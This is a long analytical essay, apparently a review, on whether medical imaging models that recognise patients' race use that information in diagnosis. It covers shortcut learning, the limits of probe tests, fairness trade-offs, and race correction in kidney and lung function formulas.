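Whether the lower score harms the second patient depends on why that group has fewer recorded diagnoses. Suppose the disease is equally common in both groups but doctors miss half of the cases in the second. The patient's true risk is then 43%, and the model fails to raise a flag that it should have raised. Among 1,000 such patients, about 430 would be sick and the model would flag none of them. Comparing the scores with the hospital's records would not reveal the mistake, because the same diagnoses are missing from the records. (The example assumes that doctors miss somewhat fewer cases when these signs are present. If they missed half of the cases regardless, the model's score would be even lower, at about 21%.)

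If the disease really is half as common in the second group, and stays that way, then 25% is the correct risk. The model without race recognition would overstate the second patient's risk and understate the first patient's. The race-recognizing model would still be less likely to flag sick patients in the second group, violating equal opportunity, but its scores would be calibrated. The recorded prevalence is the same in both cases, so the model can't use it to distinguish them.

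Jabbour and colleagues showed that networks do take shortcuts. They built training sets in which a patient attribute matched the diagnosis perfectly, and test sets in which the two were unrelated. When the attribute was sex, a model for pneumonia on MIMIC-CXR had an AUROC of 0.53, close to guessing, compared with 0.78 for a model trained on data without the correlation. Performance also fell when the attribute was race, even though the team's networks had predicted race poorly. The race test had only 111 patients, however, and a perfect correlation is far stronger than anything in ordinary hospital data. In MIMIC-CXR, the difference between White and Black patients in recorded pleural effusions is much closer to the worked example.

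A shortcut like the one in the example would be hard to find with AUROC. The shortcut multiplies the odds of everyone in a group by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ranking of patients within the group or the group's AUROC, but it does change the error rates at a shared threshold. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold* (2026) reports this pattern among 117 chest X-ray models tested at two hospitals. None had a statistically significant difference in AUROC between racial groups at either hospital. But the false positive rates differed significantly in 107 of the models at one hospital, by a median of 12 percentage points, and in 54 at the other, by a median of 6.

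One would expect this pattern if the models used race as a shortcut, but it doesn't show that they did, because a group's scores can shift in the same way if it really has more disease or more severe disease. The pattern also appeared when the network that produced the representation had random weights, so it doesn't require a network that has learned to recognize race.

### What a radiologist could notice

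Chen and colleagues distinguish between shortcuts that people can see, such as a chest tube or a watermark, and those they can't. A radiologist who knows that a model relies on chest tubes can check the image for one, but can't do the same for race because it isn't visible to people in the image. Radiologists also don't usually have demographic information when they read a scan, and in Emory University's announcement of the study, Gichoya says they don't need it to detect a tumor or a broken bone. Ghassemi told MIT EECS that superhuman abilities are generally much harder to control and regulate.

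The preprint illustrates the problem with a model that "secretly used its knowledge" of race to misclassify all Black patients, and argues that radiologists could not tell from the images that this was happening. But a radiologist who reads the same X-ray can see a missed effusion whatever the patient's race, and a model that failed for every Black patient would soon attract attention, even if nobody knew at first what the patients had in common. The journal article replaces this example with a better one, a model that makes "race-specific errors".

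A doctor who sees one patient at a time has little chance of noticing a smaller difference, such as a model missing 21% of effusions in one group and 16% in another. A hospital can detect it by comparing error rates across many patients, if it has recorded their race and has reliable diagnoses to check the model against. Gichoya and colleagues recommend this kind of audit and ask that imaging datasets include self-reported race where possible. Their statement that human oversight is "of limited use" therefore applies more to individual doctors than to institutions that collect this data.

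### Misuse and consent

The harms discussed so far are accidental, but Gichoya and colleagues also warn that people could misuse race information from images to worsen disparities, though they don't describe a case. Someone with a collection of anonymous scans could, for example, sort the patients by race and treat them differently. Race recognition would add little if that person already had the patients' records or met them face to face, and would matter most if race had been removed from the data to prevent discrimination.

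Removing race from the accompanying documents may not help either. According to MIT EECS, a study led by Hammaad Adam found that models could identify patients' race from clinical notes stripped of explicit references to it, while human experts could not.

A patient who agrees to a chest X-ray to look for pneumonia hasn't agreed to an estimate of their race or income. The insurance experiments by Chen and colleagues extend this concern to social circumstances, although those models were too weak to classify individuals reliably. Race recognition is more troubling because it is more accurate. Some of the patients whose race is missing from CheXpert may have chosen not to give it, and a model could infer it anyway.

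The same ability could also help patients. In *Hidden Racial Variables* (2023), an interview published by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, the biomedical data scientist James Zou suggests inferring race where records lack it, to check whether all groups receive similar care. This would allow audits that are now impossible, but it would mean inferring patients' race without their consent. It would also use a guess in place of self-reported race, which could be wrong more often for some groups than for others.

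Another privacy concern is that a model could reveal whether a particular patient was in its training data. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) tested whether this risk is greater for patients whose race, sex or age the model encodes more strongly. Askari and Golnari trained sets of 200 small disease classifiers on frozen representations, each on a random half of the patients, and measured how well an attacker could tell who had been included. In CheXpert, all 72 associations between the strength of encoding and a patient's exposure to this attack were statistically equivalent to zero. Removing the demographic information that a simple linear classifier could read left exposure unchanged. These results give no reason to think that encoding race makes a patient's presence in the training data easier to detect, so the consent problem is about what someone can infer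 from an image.

### When the model moves to another hospital

A shortcut that gives accurate scores in one hospital can fail in another. Suppose the recorded prevalences in the worked example were correct where the developers trained the model, but at a second hospital the disease affects 10% of the first group and 20% of the second. The model would still give the two patients scores of 43% and 25%, when their true risks are 25% and 43%, so it would flag the wrong patient. Jabbour and colleagues point out that not every correlation is dangerous in this way. For example, older adults have a higher risk of pneumonia in general, so a model that uses signs of age may work well in many hospitals.

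Such transfers are common. Ghassemi says in Trafton's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* that developers train and validate most models on data from one hospital or source before wide deployment. By May 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration had approved 882 AI-enabled medical devices, 671 of them for radiology. A faulty shortcut could therefore spread widely, though these figures do not measure how many of the devices have one.

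A model can underdiagnose a racial group without using race as a cue. Zou describes a case in which patients of one race mostly get their scans on type A machines, while most of the lung disease in the training data comes from type B machines. A model that learns to associate type B with disease will underdiagnose people scanned on type A, and therefore that racial group. The model's ability to recognize race would be a symptom of the problem rather than its cause, because the shortcut is the machine type and the model would make the same mistakes even if it couldn't recognize race.

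### What the inference from recognition to harm still needs

Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that their work "did not establish new disparities in AI model performance by race". They rely on earlier studies, including those by Seyyed-Kalantari, for evidence that models make different errors for different racial groups. They combine this evidence with their own finding that models can recognize race, and conclude that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different health outcomes. That conclusion goes further than the evidence allows, because the ability to recognize race may not explain the unequal error rates.

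Showing that race recognition is a danger in itself would require showing that a model's disease score depends on the race information it encodes. The probe can't show this, because it applies a new last layer to the representation instead of the one that makes the diagnosis. Trafton reports a later finding by Yang, Ghassemi, Gichoya and others that the models best at predicting demographics also had the largest fairness gaps. This makes it more plausible that the score depends on race information, but a third factor could produce both the better predictions and the larger gaps. A more direct test would change the encoded race information while leaving the signs of disease alone, and measure whether the score changes.

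Even if the score depends on race, that could make it more or less accurate, as the worked example shows. To tell which, researchers need a measure of disease that doesn't repeat the errors in the training labels. A wrong score harms a patient only if it changes their care, which depends on the threshold and on what doctors do with the result.

The argument is therefore stronger evidence that harm is possible than of how large it would be, and the experiments don't support the word "enormous". Still, hospitals have good reason not to assume that a model is fair just because its only input is images. The danger also depends on what developers train the model to predict. Ziad Obermeyer of the University of California, Berkeley, who worked with Pierson on the knee X-rays, told MIT EECS that algorithms trained on patients' own experience of pain found sources of knee pain that radiologists disproportionately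 missed in Black patients.

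## The case that recognising race is not the same as using it

Ben Glocker, Charles Jones, Mélanie Bernhardt and Stefan Winzeck of Imperial College London raised a detailed objection to this warning. They posted the first version in October 2021 as *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*. They accept that networks can recognize race and that a disease model might use this ability as a shortcut, but they dispute what Gichoya and colleagues inferred from the probe. They argue that race information in a disease model's representation is "not a sufficient indication" that the model uses it.

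### Three ways two tasks can be related

They explain this with a toy problem in which a model represents each colored shape by two numbers. One task is to tell blue shapes from orange ones, and the other is to tell crosses from circles.

- The tasks may share nothing. Color depends only on the first number and shape only on the second, so a probe for shape fails on a model that has kept only what it needs for color.
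- The tasks may share features but weigh them differently. Each task needs both numbers, so a probe for shape succeeds, but knowing the shape doesn't help with the color.
- The outputs may be bound together. If most crosses are blue, solving one task largely solves the other.

In medical imaging, disease takes the place of color and race takes the place of shape. Where race should play no part in a diagnosis, Glocker and colleagues would avoid models whose disease and race outputs are linked. They call models in which the two outputs only share features "potentially safe to use".

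Of these relationships, only bound outputs can make a diagnosis unfair, and they don't always do so. If effusions are more common in White patients, a perfect effusion detector will flag those patients more often, so its output will carry some information about race even if it responds only to fluid. At the effusion rates recorded in MIMIC-CXR, the detector's results alone would distinguish White from Black patients with an AUROC of 0.555. In *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) use a simulation to show that the more diseases a model labels correctly, the easier it becomes to identify a patient's group from the labels alone.

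### A probe that succeeds for no reason

A model can contain a patient's race and build its score from the same features, yet still give a score unrelated to race, as a small example shows. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers that vary independently between patients and follow the same bell curve around zero. Patients have the disease if the sum of the numbers is positive. They belong to the first racial group if the difference (the first number minus the second) is positive, and otherwise to the second group. The disease model uses the sum as its score.

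| First number | Second number | Sum | Disease | Difference | Racial group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 | yes | 0.8 | first |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | yes | −0.8 | second |
| −0.3 | −0.9 | −1.2 | no | 0.6 | first |
| −0.9 | −0.3 | −1.2 | no | −0.6 | second |

Every patient has an equally common counterpart with the two numbers swapped, because both numbers follow the same curve. Swapping them leaves the sum unchanged but reverses the sign of the difference, so the counterparts have the same disease score but belong to different groups. The scores therefore have the same distribution in both groups, and guessing race from the score gives an AUROC of 0.5. However, a probe learns its own weights, so it can subtract the second number from the first and identify every patient's group, giving an AUROC of 1.

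Examining the numbers one at a time would also be misleading. Each number predicts both race and the disease with an AUROC of 0.83. The model adds these numbers to get the disease score, and the information about race cancels out in the sum.

### What a probe can establish

A successful probe is still necessary evidence that a model uses race. If the model's disease scores run higher in one racial group, the weights in its prediction layer already separate the groups to some extent. A probe could copy those weights, so with enough data it should separate the groups at least as well. If the probe does no better than guessing, that is strong evidence against a difference in scores, but a successful probe doesn't show that one exists.

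Glocker and colleagues compare the probe to a diagnostic test with 100% sensitivity and unknown specificity, meaning that it never misses a case but gives false alarms at an unknown rate. Suppose 10 of 100 disease models use race, and the probe is positive for all 10. If it is also positive for 9 of the other 90, a model with a positive result has about an even chance of using race (10 in 19). If it is positive for all 90, the chance is still 10%, the same as before the test. In one of the team's controls, the probe also found race in a network trained only on everyday photographs, which suggests that false alarms are common.

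A higher probe score doesn't show that a model uses what it encodes, either. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, demonstrated this for age. They trained models to detect effusions on two versions of a public chest X-ray collection. Patients with effusions were about 11 years older on average than those without in the first version, and roughly the same age in the second. The team then compared models that encoded age about equally well, so that probes predicted patients' ages from them with an average error of about nine years. Performance differed by 47% per decade of patients' age in the models trained on the first version, but by only 1.6% in those trained on the second. This difference came from the correlation between age and effusion in the training data, which the probe couldn't detect.

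### Why a gap does not reveal its cause

Unequal error rates don't show that a model uses race either, because racial groups in hospital data also differ in age, disease prevalence, label quality and how technicians take their images. Any of these differences can produce a gap in a model that ignores race. Some of the gaps that Glocker and colleagues found shrank when they matched the groups in their test data for age and prevalence. Two commentaries in *Nature Medicine*, one of them *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (2022), raised similar objections to the underdiagnosis study by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues.

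The Imperial laboratory later developed this objection into a general account of how bias enters a dataset, building on Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, a paper that appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2024, divide the content of an image into signs of the disease, X_Z, and features that reveal the patient's group, X_A. With Y for the label, a dataset is free of bias if

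P(Y | X_Z, X_A) = P(Y | X_Z).

Under this condition, someone who already knows the signs of disease learns nothing more about the label from the patient's group. A dataset can violate it in three main ways, each of which can be fair or unfair, as the paper's hypothetical examples show.

| Disparity | What differs between groups | Fair example | Unfair example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | How common the disease is in the data | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people | Unequal access to skin clinics distorts how common a disease appears in each racial group |
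| Presentation | What the same disease looks like | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because breast density differs | Doctors in one region refer patients for ultrasound at a later stage |
| Annotation | How patients get their labels | Doctors consider age when they diagnose osteoporosis | Labeling software makes more errors on reports in one language |

To separate fair from unfair cases, Jones and colleagues suggest imagining an unbiased hospital and asking whether the link between group and label would still exist there. The link between age and Alzheimer's disease would, so a model should use it. The labeling errors would not exist there, and the best remedy may be to relabel the data. The data alone can't distinguish the fair example in each row from the unfair one, so every fairness measure and remedy relies on an assumption about causes and an ethical judgment about which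 causes a model may reflect. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) repeats this conclusion.

The effusion records in MIMIC-CXR show how hard this is. Black patients may have fewer recorded effusions because they are younger on average (a disparity in prevalence), because radiologists overlook more of their effusions (annotation), or because they come to the emergency department at a different stage of illness (presentation). More than one of these explanations may be true, and in each case a model trained on the records could give Black patients lower scores.

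This uncertainty also limits the reassurance that critics of the warning can offer, because neither a gap nor its disappearance after matching establishes whether a model uses race. Researchers match the groups by recorded prevalence, and the records may be wrong. Glocker and colleagues acknowledge that resampling can't correct label errors.

### Training gives the model a reason

Disease and race are unrelated in the worked example but often related in hospital records. When they are related, standard training rewards a model for using race, if only slightly. The Imperial laboratory's own theory implies this. Jones and colleagues write that disease models often learn to predict a patient's group, and that this happens when a dataset violates the no-bias condition, because group information then improves performance on the training data. This can't fully explain why models encode race, since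 the network trained on photographs encoded it without any such incentive. But the theory does predict that models will use race when the data are biased.

Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, tested this prediction. Their starting point is an identity from probability theory. For an image x, a label y and a group a,

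p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, a) p(a | x),

where the sum runs over the groups. The last term is the chance that the image comes from group a. If the image reveals the group, this term is close to 1 for the patient's true group, and the model can learn a separate rule for each group. Otherwise, it has to apply a blend of the rules to everyone. In the earlier example of two patients with identical signs of lung disease, this is why only the model that recognized race failed to flag the second patient.

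To simulate missed diagnoses, the team took real datasets and labeled 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy. It did this for eleven combinations of dataset and patient attribute, and tested the models on the original labels. Where a network could recognize the group with an AUROC of less than 0.9, accuracy did not fall significantly. Where recognition was easier, accuracy fell more, mostly for the mislabeled group. Race in chest X-rays is in this higher range, with AUROCs of 0.94 in CheXpert and 0.95 in MIMIC-CXR for distinguishing White patients from all others. So although a model that encodes race doesn't necessarily use it, easy recognition matters because it can let the model reproduce errors that affect only one group.

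Models trained on the original labels did not encode significantly more about a group when it was easier to recognize, so the team concluded that the models don't appear to exploit this information. This evidence is weak because it comes from eleven data points and from the probe, whose exact score Glocker and colleagues had called "uninformative".

### Weak dependence is hard to see

Glocker and colleagues report no strong evidence that their disease models use race, but they add that their methods, which rely partly on inspecting plots by eye, could miss weak correlations. Some of their statistical tests did find associations between race and the disease outputs.

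A weak correlation can still matter to patients. Suppose the scores of healthy patients follow bell curves in two racial groups, with averages 0.18 standard deviations apart. The curves overlap by 93%, so a plot would show almost no difference. But a threshold that wrongly flags 20% of healthy patients in one group would wrongly flag about 25% in the other.

Later papers have sometimes omitted this caution. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites the similar encoding in disease models and the photograph-trained network as a sign that racial shortcut learning occurred "only to a minor degree, if at all". But similar encoding doesn't show that a disease model ignores race, just as encoding alone doesn't show that it uses race. A prediction layer can use race information that was in the network before disease training began, so encoding doesn't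 have to increase for the model to start using it.

### A safe model can become unsafe

Even if a model's scores are unrelated to race, retraining can change that. In the worked example, suppose a developer retrains only the prediction layer on another hospital's data, and the weight on the second number falls from 1 to 0.8. The two groups' average scores then differ by about 0.18 standard deviations. The representation hasn't changed, so the probe's AUROC is 1 both before and after retraining.

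Foundation models are large networks designed for this kind of reuse, with developers adapting them to many tasks. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* describes one trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States. Outside developers can't change the network, but they can send it images and train their own prediction models on the representations it returns. *AI Chest X-Ray Model Analysis Reveals Race and Sex Bias*, an announcement by the Radiological Society of North America, reports that Glocker's study of this network found uneven performance across patient groups and concluded that the network may be unsafe for clinical use.

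*Persistent Demographic Information in X-ray Foundation Embeddings*, by a team that includes Celi and Seyyed-Kalantari, treats encoding race as a risk in itself. The reuse of embeddings supports that view, because a company that releases a representation containing race can't know how much weight others will give it. Brown and colleagues agree that encoding doesn't prove use, but warn that it has "potential for misuse" even when tests find no shortcut. A finding that a model doesn't use race therefore applies only to the prediction layer and patient population tested, and developers need to test again when either changes.

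## The case that race-related information can belong in a diagnosis

Both sides of the dispute over whether disease models depend on race have mostly treated such dependence as a fault. Some researchers question that assumption, though they don't defend shortcuts. Some differences between racial groups may have a clinical basis, and a model that ignores them could make worse diagnoses.

### Why blindness could do harm

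Race can stand in for an unmeasured factor that affects health. Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, think that racial differences in large health datasets often reflect the effects of racism, such as prolonged stress, rather than genes. They criticize race adjustment, but their explanation implies that race can help predict disease. If stress raises a patient's risk and the hospital has no record of it, race carries some of the missing information.

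Removing that information can hurt the group that the removal was meant to protect. In the earlier example of two patients with identical signs of lung disease, the model that didn't recognize race gave both a score of 35%, although the first patient's risk was 43% if the records were right. Suppose the first patient belongs to a disadvantaged group and the hospital flags scores of 40% or more. The model that doesn't recognize race then misses every sick person in that group who has these signs, while the model that recognizes race flags them all.

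Detecting bias also requires race data. According to Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations* (2026), Medicare officials stopped collecting some information on race and ethnicity in July 2025. Without that information in the mortality calculations, thousands of dialysis centers could appear to perform better or worse, even if their care stays the same. An agency that doesn't know patients' race also can't check whether the centers serve racial groups equally well.

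This last argument supports recording race, which is different from letting a diagnosis depend on it. Vyas and colleagues accept recording race but are wary of using it in diagnosis. They write that physicians should not "ignore race", but they distinguish statistics that describe inequality from tools that guide doctors' decisions.

### Learning from patients instead of radiologists

A study of knee pain is the best-known example of finding useful information that standard diagnosis had missed. Black patients with knee osteoarthritis, a breakdown of the joint, report more pain than other patients whose X-rays look equally bad to radiologists. Either something outside the knee, such as stress, adds to their pain, or radiologists miss causes inside it when they grade the X-rays. Researchers developed the standard grading scale, which runs from 0 to 4, decades ago in white British populations.

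In 2021, Emma Pierson, Ziad Obermeyer and three other researchers tested these explanations on 4,172 people in the United States who had osteoarthritis or a high risk of it. They trained a network to predict each patient's own pain score from an X-ray, using 25,049 observations (each of one knee at one visit) from 2,877 people. They then tested the network on 11,320 observations from the other 1,295 people. The network never received race as an input.

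The pain score runs from 0 to 100, and lower scores mean more pain. In the test group, Black patients scored 10.6 points lower on average than other patients, nearly all of whom were White. The team measured severity in two ways and calculated, for each, how much of this gap remained between patients with the same severity.

| Measure of severity held constant | Remaining gap in pain score | Share of the gap explained (95% confidence interval) |
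|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | – |
| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 | 9% (3–16%) |
| Pain predicted by the network | 6.1 | 43% (33–56%) |

Much of the extra pain therefore seems to have causes that are visible in the knee but missing from the standard grade. But the network could also have narrowed the gap by recognizing race and learning that Black patients report more pain, which would reveal nothing about their knees. The team found that the predictions still tracked pain after controlling for race, income and education, and that they were more accurate than the radiologists' grade within each group. So the network did more than recognize race, but these checks don't show how much race recognition contributed.

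In a more informative experiment, the team retrained the network without any Black patients, so it could not learn that Black patients report more pain. It still explained about a fifth of the racial gap in pain, 2.3 times as much as the radiologists' grade did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse sets explained 4.9 times as much as the grade. The additional improvement could come from signs of damage that are more common in Black patients or from race recognition. Gichoya and colleagues remark that this model could not identify race, which favors the first explanation.

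The result depended on the choice of training label. According to slides that the National Academies published about the study, developers usually train an algorithm to match human performance, which is "exactly what we don't want to do" if radiologists overlook causes of pain in disadvantaged groups. A network trained to reproduce the grade could have scored almost perfectly while missing whatever the grade misses. Pain reports are also an imperfect label, because they reflect much more than the state of the knee. The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade. But it could learn only the part of pain that correlates with something in the image.

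The choice of label could also affect treatment. The team simulated a rule under which patients with both severe pain and severe damage are considered for knee replacement. With the radiologists' grade, 11% of Black patients' knees qualified. With the network's measure, 22% did, although the total number of knees counted as severely damaged was the same. The simulation doesn't show that the additional patients would benefit from surgery, and the researchers could not tell which features of the knee the network used.

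According to *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, a philosophical paper, the study is novel because the team built the model to remedy a disparity. The study suggests that features more common in one racial group can be real signs of disease, and a method that removes everything related to race might remove these too. It is not evidence that a model should use a patient's race.

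### The argument against invariant models

Petersen and colleagues examine the consequences of requiring models not to encode patients' race, sex or age. The simplest version requires the model's representation to have the same distribution in every group, so that no probe can do better than guessing. The model's decisions then satisfy demographic parity, so a breast cancer model would have to flag men as often as women. The difference in prevalence between the groups sets a minimum for the errors this causes. Petersen and colleagues accept that parity may be a reasonable goal for distributing scarce resources, but not for predicting disease.

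Developers could instead require the score distributions to match only among patients with the same diagnosis. This allows for differences in prevalence and gives the groups equal error rates. But it usually prevents the score from being calibrated within groups, because of the conflict described earlier. It is also stricter than necessary, since developers can equalize error rates at a threshold without matching the full distributions.

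Patients with the same diagnosis can differ in severity. Suppose doctors rate a disease from 1 to 10, and sick patients in one racial group range from 2 to 6, while those in the other range from 6 to 10 because they get care later. To avoid encoding race, a network must make the two distributions match. If it also keeps the patients in each group in order of severity, it must treat a 6 as the worst case in the first group and the mildest in the second. Two equally ill patients then get different scores because of their race, which the network has to infer. Petersen and colleagues conclude that a rule against encoding race can require unequal treatment, which then happens in the part of the network that builds the representation.

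A disease can also be harder to see in one group, for instance because more breast or fat tissue obscures the image. The model should then be less confident about those patients, but matching the distributions prevents this. Distributions that match on one dataset may not match on another.

Perhaps developers should regulate the diagnosis instead of the representation, by requiring that it stay the same if the patient's race were different and everything else were equal. This is closer to what people fear about race recognition, but it is difficult to say what "everything else" includes. In an example from Petersen and colleagues, turning a woman's chest X-ray into that of an otherwise identical man might require changing the shape of the torso, the distribution of tissue, the size of the organs and the typical form of the disease. If all of these change, the requirement leads back to matching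 distributions among patients with the same diagnosis. If only some do, someone has to choose which, and needs a correct account of how sex affects each of them. In 2023, Petersen and colleagues knew of no work on medical images that had done this. Race is harder still, because it is a social category with no agreed list of physical effects.

Petersen and colleagues also suggest that encoding race-related information could be beneficial. Hospital forms record race in a few categories, whereas a network can represent physical traits on a continuous scale and keep only those that matter for the disease. This might serve a patient of mixed race better. They call the idea "highly idealized", and their evidence for it is weak. They cite the disease model tested by Glocker and colleagues, which encoded race less strongly than a model trained to predict race. This shows that a model trained to detect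 disease keeps less information about race, but not that the information it keeps is medically relevant.

Petersen and colleagues make a convincing case against strict invariance as a general definition of fairness. They rely on theory and a simulation rather than tests on patients' images, so they don't show how often real diseases differ between racial groups in ways that would make invariance harmful. They also accept that milder methods, which only discourage a network from encoding more about race than it needs, may help.

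### Race correction in kidney and lung tests

Doctors have long used tools that openly adjust for race. They estimate how well the kidneys filter blood by measuring creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. Black people had higher average creatinine levels than White people, and some researchers attributed this to greater muscle mass. The developers of the standard formulas therefore assumed that the same creatinine level meant better kidney function in a Black patient, and multiplied Black patients' estimates by 1.21 in one formula and 1.159 in another.

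In the United States, patients who are not yet on dialysis can begin to accumulate waiting time for a kidney transplant when their estimated kidney function falls to 20. Adjusting for race would raise a Black patient's estimate from 18 to about 21, so the patient could not begin accumulating time until their kidneys got worse.

The race correction for lung function lowers the expected result. US spirometers, which measure how much air a person can breathe out and how fast, have used corrections of 10–15% for Black patients and 4–6% for Asian patients. If a patient breathes out 3 liters and the expected volume is 4, the result is 75% of normal. A 15% correction lowers the expected volume to 3.4 liters, so the same 3 liters becomes 88% of normal. Durham (2025) reports that the correction makes it harder for Black people to get on the transplant waiting list.

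Vyas and colleagues object that developers added race to such tools because it correlated with the outcome, often without knowing why. One calculator predicts whether a woman who has had a cesarean section can give birth vaginally. Marital status and type of insurance also correlated with success in the underlying data, but the developers left those out and kept race and ethnicity. A score for kidney stones gave "nonblack" patients 3 points out of a possible 13, but when researchers tested the score on other patients, race did not predict kidney stones.

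Vyas and colleagues accept that a correction might be justified if race reliably tracked relevant genetic differences, but they consider this very unlikely. Lin (2025), in *Research Supports Moving Away from Reliance on Race as a Risk Factor*, describes later evidence from more than 230,000 people, whose genes varied gradually within self-identified racial groups. Racial categories also fit some patients poorly. A National Academies publication describes a woman with one Black parent who identified as Black but asked her kidney doctor to list her as White so that she would qualify for the transplant list.

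Supporters of the kidney correction warned that ending it could lead to overdiagnosis and overtreatment of Black patients. Their concern is valid if creatinine is higher in Black patients with equally healthy kidneys, because a formula without race would then underestimate their kidney function. Vyas and colleagues answer that as long as the cause of the difference is uncertain, doctors should prefer the practice that may reduce inequality. This is partly a judgment that a late transplant is worse than unnecessary treatment. David Jones, one of the critics, acknowledges in The Markup (2025) that many race-adjusted tools began as efforts to help Black patients.

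Removing race from a clinical tool can lead to more care for Black patients in some cases and less in others. *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making*, a brief from the US health policy organization KFF, lists a heart disease calculator that rated Black patients as higher-risk than otherwise similar patients, which could lead doctors to prescribe them more cholesterol-lowering drugs. Without race, such a tool could recommend treatment to fewer Black patients. According to Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), an opinion piece by a doctor who welcomes the change, race-free equations for heart risk became standard in March 2026.

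### What changed after removal

KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), a review published in November, describes a growing number of medical specialties and institutions that have moved away from race-based tools. CERCA, a New York City coalition against race-based algorithms, successfully pressed the American Thoracic Society to update its advice on abandoning race-based equations for lung tests. But the change is far from complete. In 2025, For The Record cited a study in which only seven of 48 clinical calculators had dropped race. McGovern's *From Equation to Equity* (2026) reports that health systems have adopted even the 2021 race-free kidney formula unevenly.

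Kidney transplants provide the clearest evidence of what removing race from a formula does for patients. Durham reports that the United Network for Organ Sharing, which runs the US transplant system, banned race-based kidney estimates in July 2022. In January 2023, it told transplant programs to correct the waiting times of Black patients whom the old formula had delayed. Over the following year, 32% of Black candidates' listings were corrected, according to CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus.

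A later study, announced by the hospital system Mass General Brigham, covered transplants from January 2022 to June 2025. More than 21,000 candidates had their waiting times corrected and were credited with about 1.7 additional years. Transplants among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings after the policy change. Because the study compared the periods before and after the change, other developments may have contributed to the increase. It also measures the effect of restoring patients' lost waiting time, not the effect of a more accurate formula.

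The correction itself required race data because transplant programs had to identify their Black candidates. In an interview with Healio (2023), the physician Helen Burstin calls this the best example of an acceptable use of race, because its purpose is to reduce a known inequity.

An earlier study of more than 56,000 patients in the Boston area, described by Consumer Reports, found that a third of Black patients would move to a more severe stage of kidney disease without the race adjustment. The finding doesn't show which diagnosis was right. Researchers would have to compare the estimates with and without the adjustment to a direct measurement of kidney function.

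### Open formulas and unseen adjustments

Anyone can read the kidney formula, see the factor of 1.159 and calculate which patients it delayed. This made it possible to challenge the correction, remove it and compensate patients. If an image model adjusts for race, the adjustment may be spread over thousands of weights and vary from patient to patient. Developers can't delete it as they would a factor in a formula, and the hospital may not know it exists. The woman who asked to be listed as White could influence the formula's result, but changing her record would not affect a model that receives only her X-ray.

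But publishing a formula doesn't ensure that patients know about it. The National Academies publication also describes doctors who don't tell Black patients that race affects a decision about their care, and Burstin suspects that many physicians don't know how many of their tools include race.

Vyas and colleagues propose three questions for any race correction: whether robust evidence supports it, whether it has a plausible causal explanation, and whether it would reduce or increase inequality. Researchers can investigate all three for a published correction factor, but if the adjustment is hidden inside an image model, they first have to establish that it exists and how large it is. An image model could still have an advantage over the formula if it responds to the patient's body instead of the race recorded on a form, but it might equally have learned the hospital's practices. A model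 that openly takes race as an input would be easier to examine, though it raises its own legal questions.

### When each side is right

Race-related information can belong in a diagnosis only if there is a real difference between the groups, a condition the kidney stone score did not meet. The difference must also hold from one hospital to the next, which is doubtful if it comes from local pollution or poor access to a clinic.

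Even a large, stable difference is misleading if it comes from missed diagnoses. To rule that out, researchers need a measure of disease that is independent of the diagnoses, just as the patients' pain reports provided an independent check on the radiologists' grade.

The case for using race also weakens when doctors can measure the underlying cause directly, because a direct measurement keeps the useful information without assuming that everyone in a racial group is alike. Pharmacy Times (2026) reports that international kidney guidelines from 2024 reject race as a variable, and describes formulas that add cystatin C, another substance in the blood, as promising when doctors need more precision. Vyas and colleagues mention a proposal to test donors for variants of the APOL1 gene instead of using race in the index for donated kidneys, which counts a Black donor as a higher risk.

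If a difference between racial groups is real, stable and accurately measured, and nobody can measure its cause, a model that ignores it will make avoidable errors. Few of the differences in chest X-ray data have been shown to meet these conditions. Black patients in MIMIC-CXR have fewer recorded effusions, but nobody knows how many their radiologists missed, so the records don't justify either using that difference or removing it.

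## Whether disease models use the race they encode

Whether race-related information belongs in a diagnosis matters in practice only if disease models use it. Researchers have mostly tested this indirectly, because networks spread race information and signs of disease over the same numbers, which makes it hard to change one without changing the other.

### Probing networks that had no reason to learn race

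Glocker and colleagues checked what a race probe can show by running it on networks that couldn't have learned race as a shortcut. They first applied the probe to a DenseNet-121 they had trained to detect 14 findings in CheXpert, then to three other networks. One was trained on the same findings using only White patients, one was trained to classify everyday photographs, and one was untrained, with random weights. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing each group from the other two.

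| Backbone | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease model, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease model, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Network trained on photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

A model trained only on White patients can't learn to associate race with disease, and the photograph network was trained without X-rays. Yet the probe recognized race about as well from these networks as from the ordinary disease model, probably because a backbone summarizes the shapes, textures and brightness of any image, and a probe can extract race from that summary even if it was made for another purpose. Some of the information remains even when the network's weights are random.

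These controls show that an AUROC of 0.78, though well above the 0.5 expected by chance, is no better than the score of a network that never learned about disease. The pattern on MIMIC-CXR was similar, so the probe scores of 0.80 to 0.86 that Gichoya's team obtained there are not, by themselves, evidence that disease training taught the model to recognize race.

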